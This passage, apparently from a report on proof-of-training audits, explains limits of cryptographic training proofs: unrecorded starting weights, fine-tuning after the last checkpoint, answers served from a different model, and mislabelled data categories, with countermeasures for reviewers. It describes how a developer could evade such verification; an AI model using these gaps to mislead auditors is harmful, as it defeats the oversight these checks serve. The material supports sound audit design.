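Every proof starts from some set of weights and doesn't record the text that shaped them. For models trained from scratch, Choi and colleagues address this by requiring that the random starting weights be generated from the seed. Their argument that a developer couldn't search for a seed leading to a model it had already trained is informal and depends on assumptions about how neural networks learn. If the developer openly starts from an existing model, as in LoRA fine-tuning, the proof covers only the training after that point. Proofs also don't cover the training of other models that helped make the data, so a developer can prove that it trained on a set of synthetic documents without revealing which model wrote them or what that model was trained on.

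Training can also continue after the last checkpoint on record, and Baines and colleagues showed that a little fine-tuning can reverse a model's preference. A reviewer should therefore compare the hash of the last checkpoint with that of the model the developer sells, or ask for a record of the training in between. The developer could still send customers' questions to a different model. Systems such as *ZKTorch* (2025) could prove that a particular answer came from the committed weights, but each proof takes 23 minutes for GPT-J, so a developer could do this only for occasional checks.

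None of these methods tests the category labels. A hash depends on the characters in a file, not on its label. If a developer labelled 100 billion tokens of forum posts as books, the checks of data order, extra fit and replay would all still pass. The reviewer can discover the mislabelling only by classifying a sample of the text, and should draw that sample from the same committed batch list that the replays use. Otherwise the developer could supply one list for labelling and another for replay.
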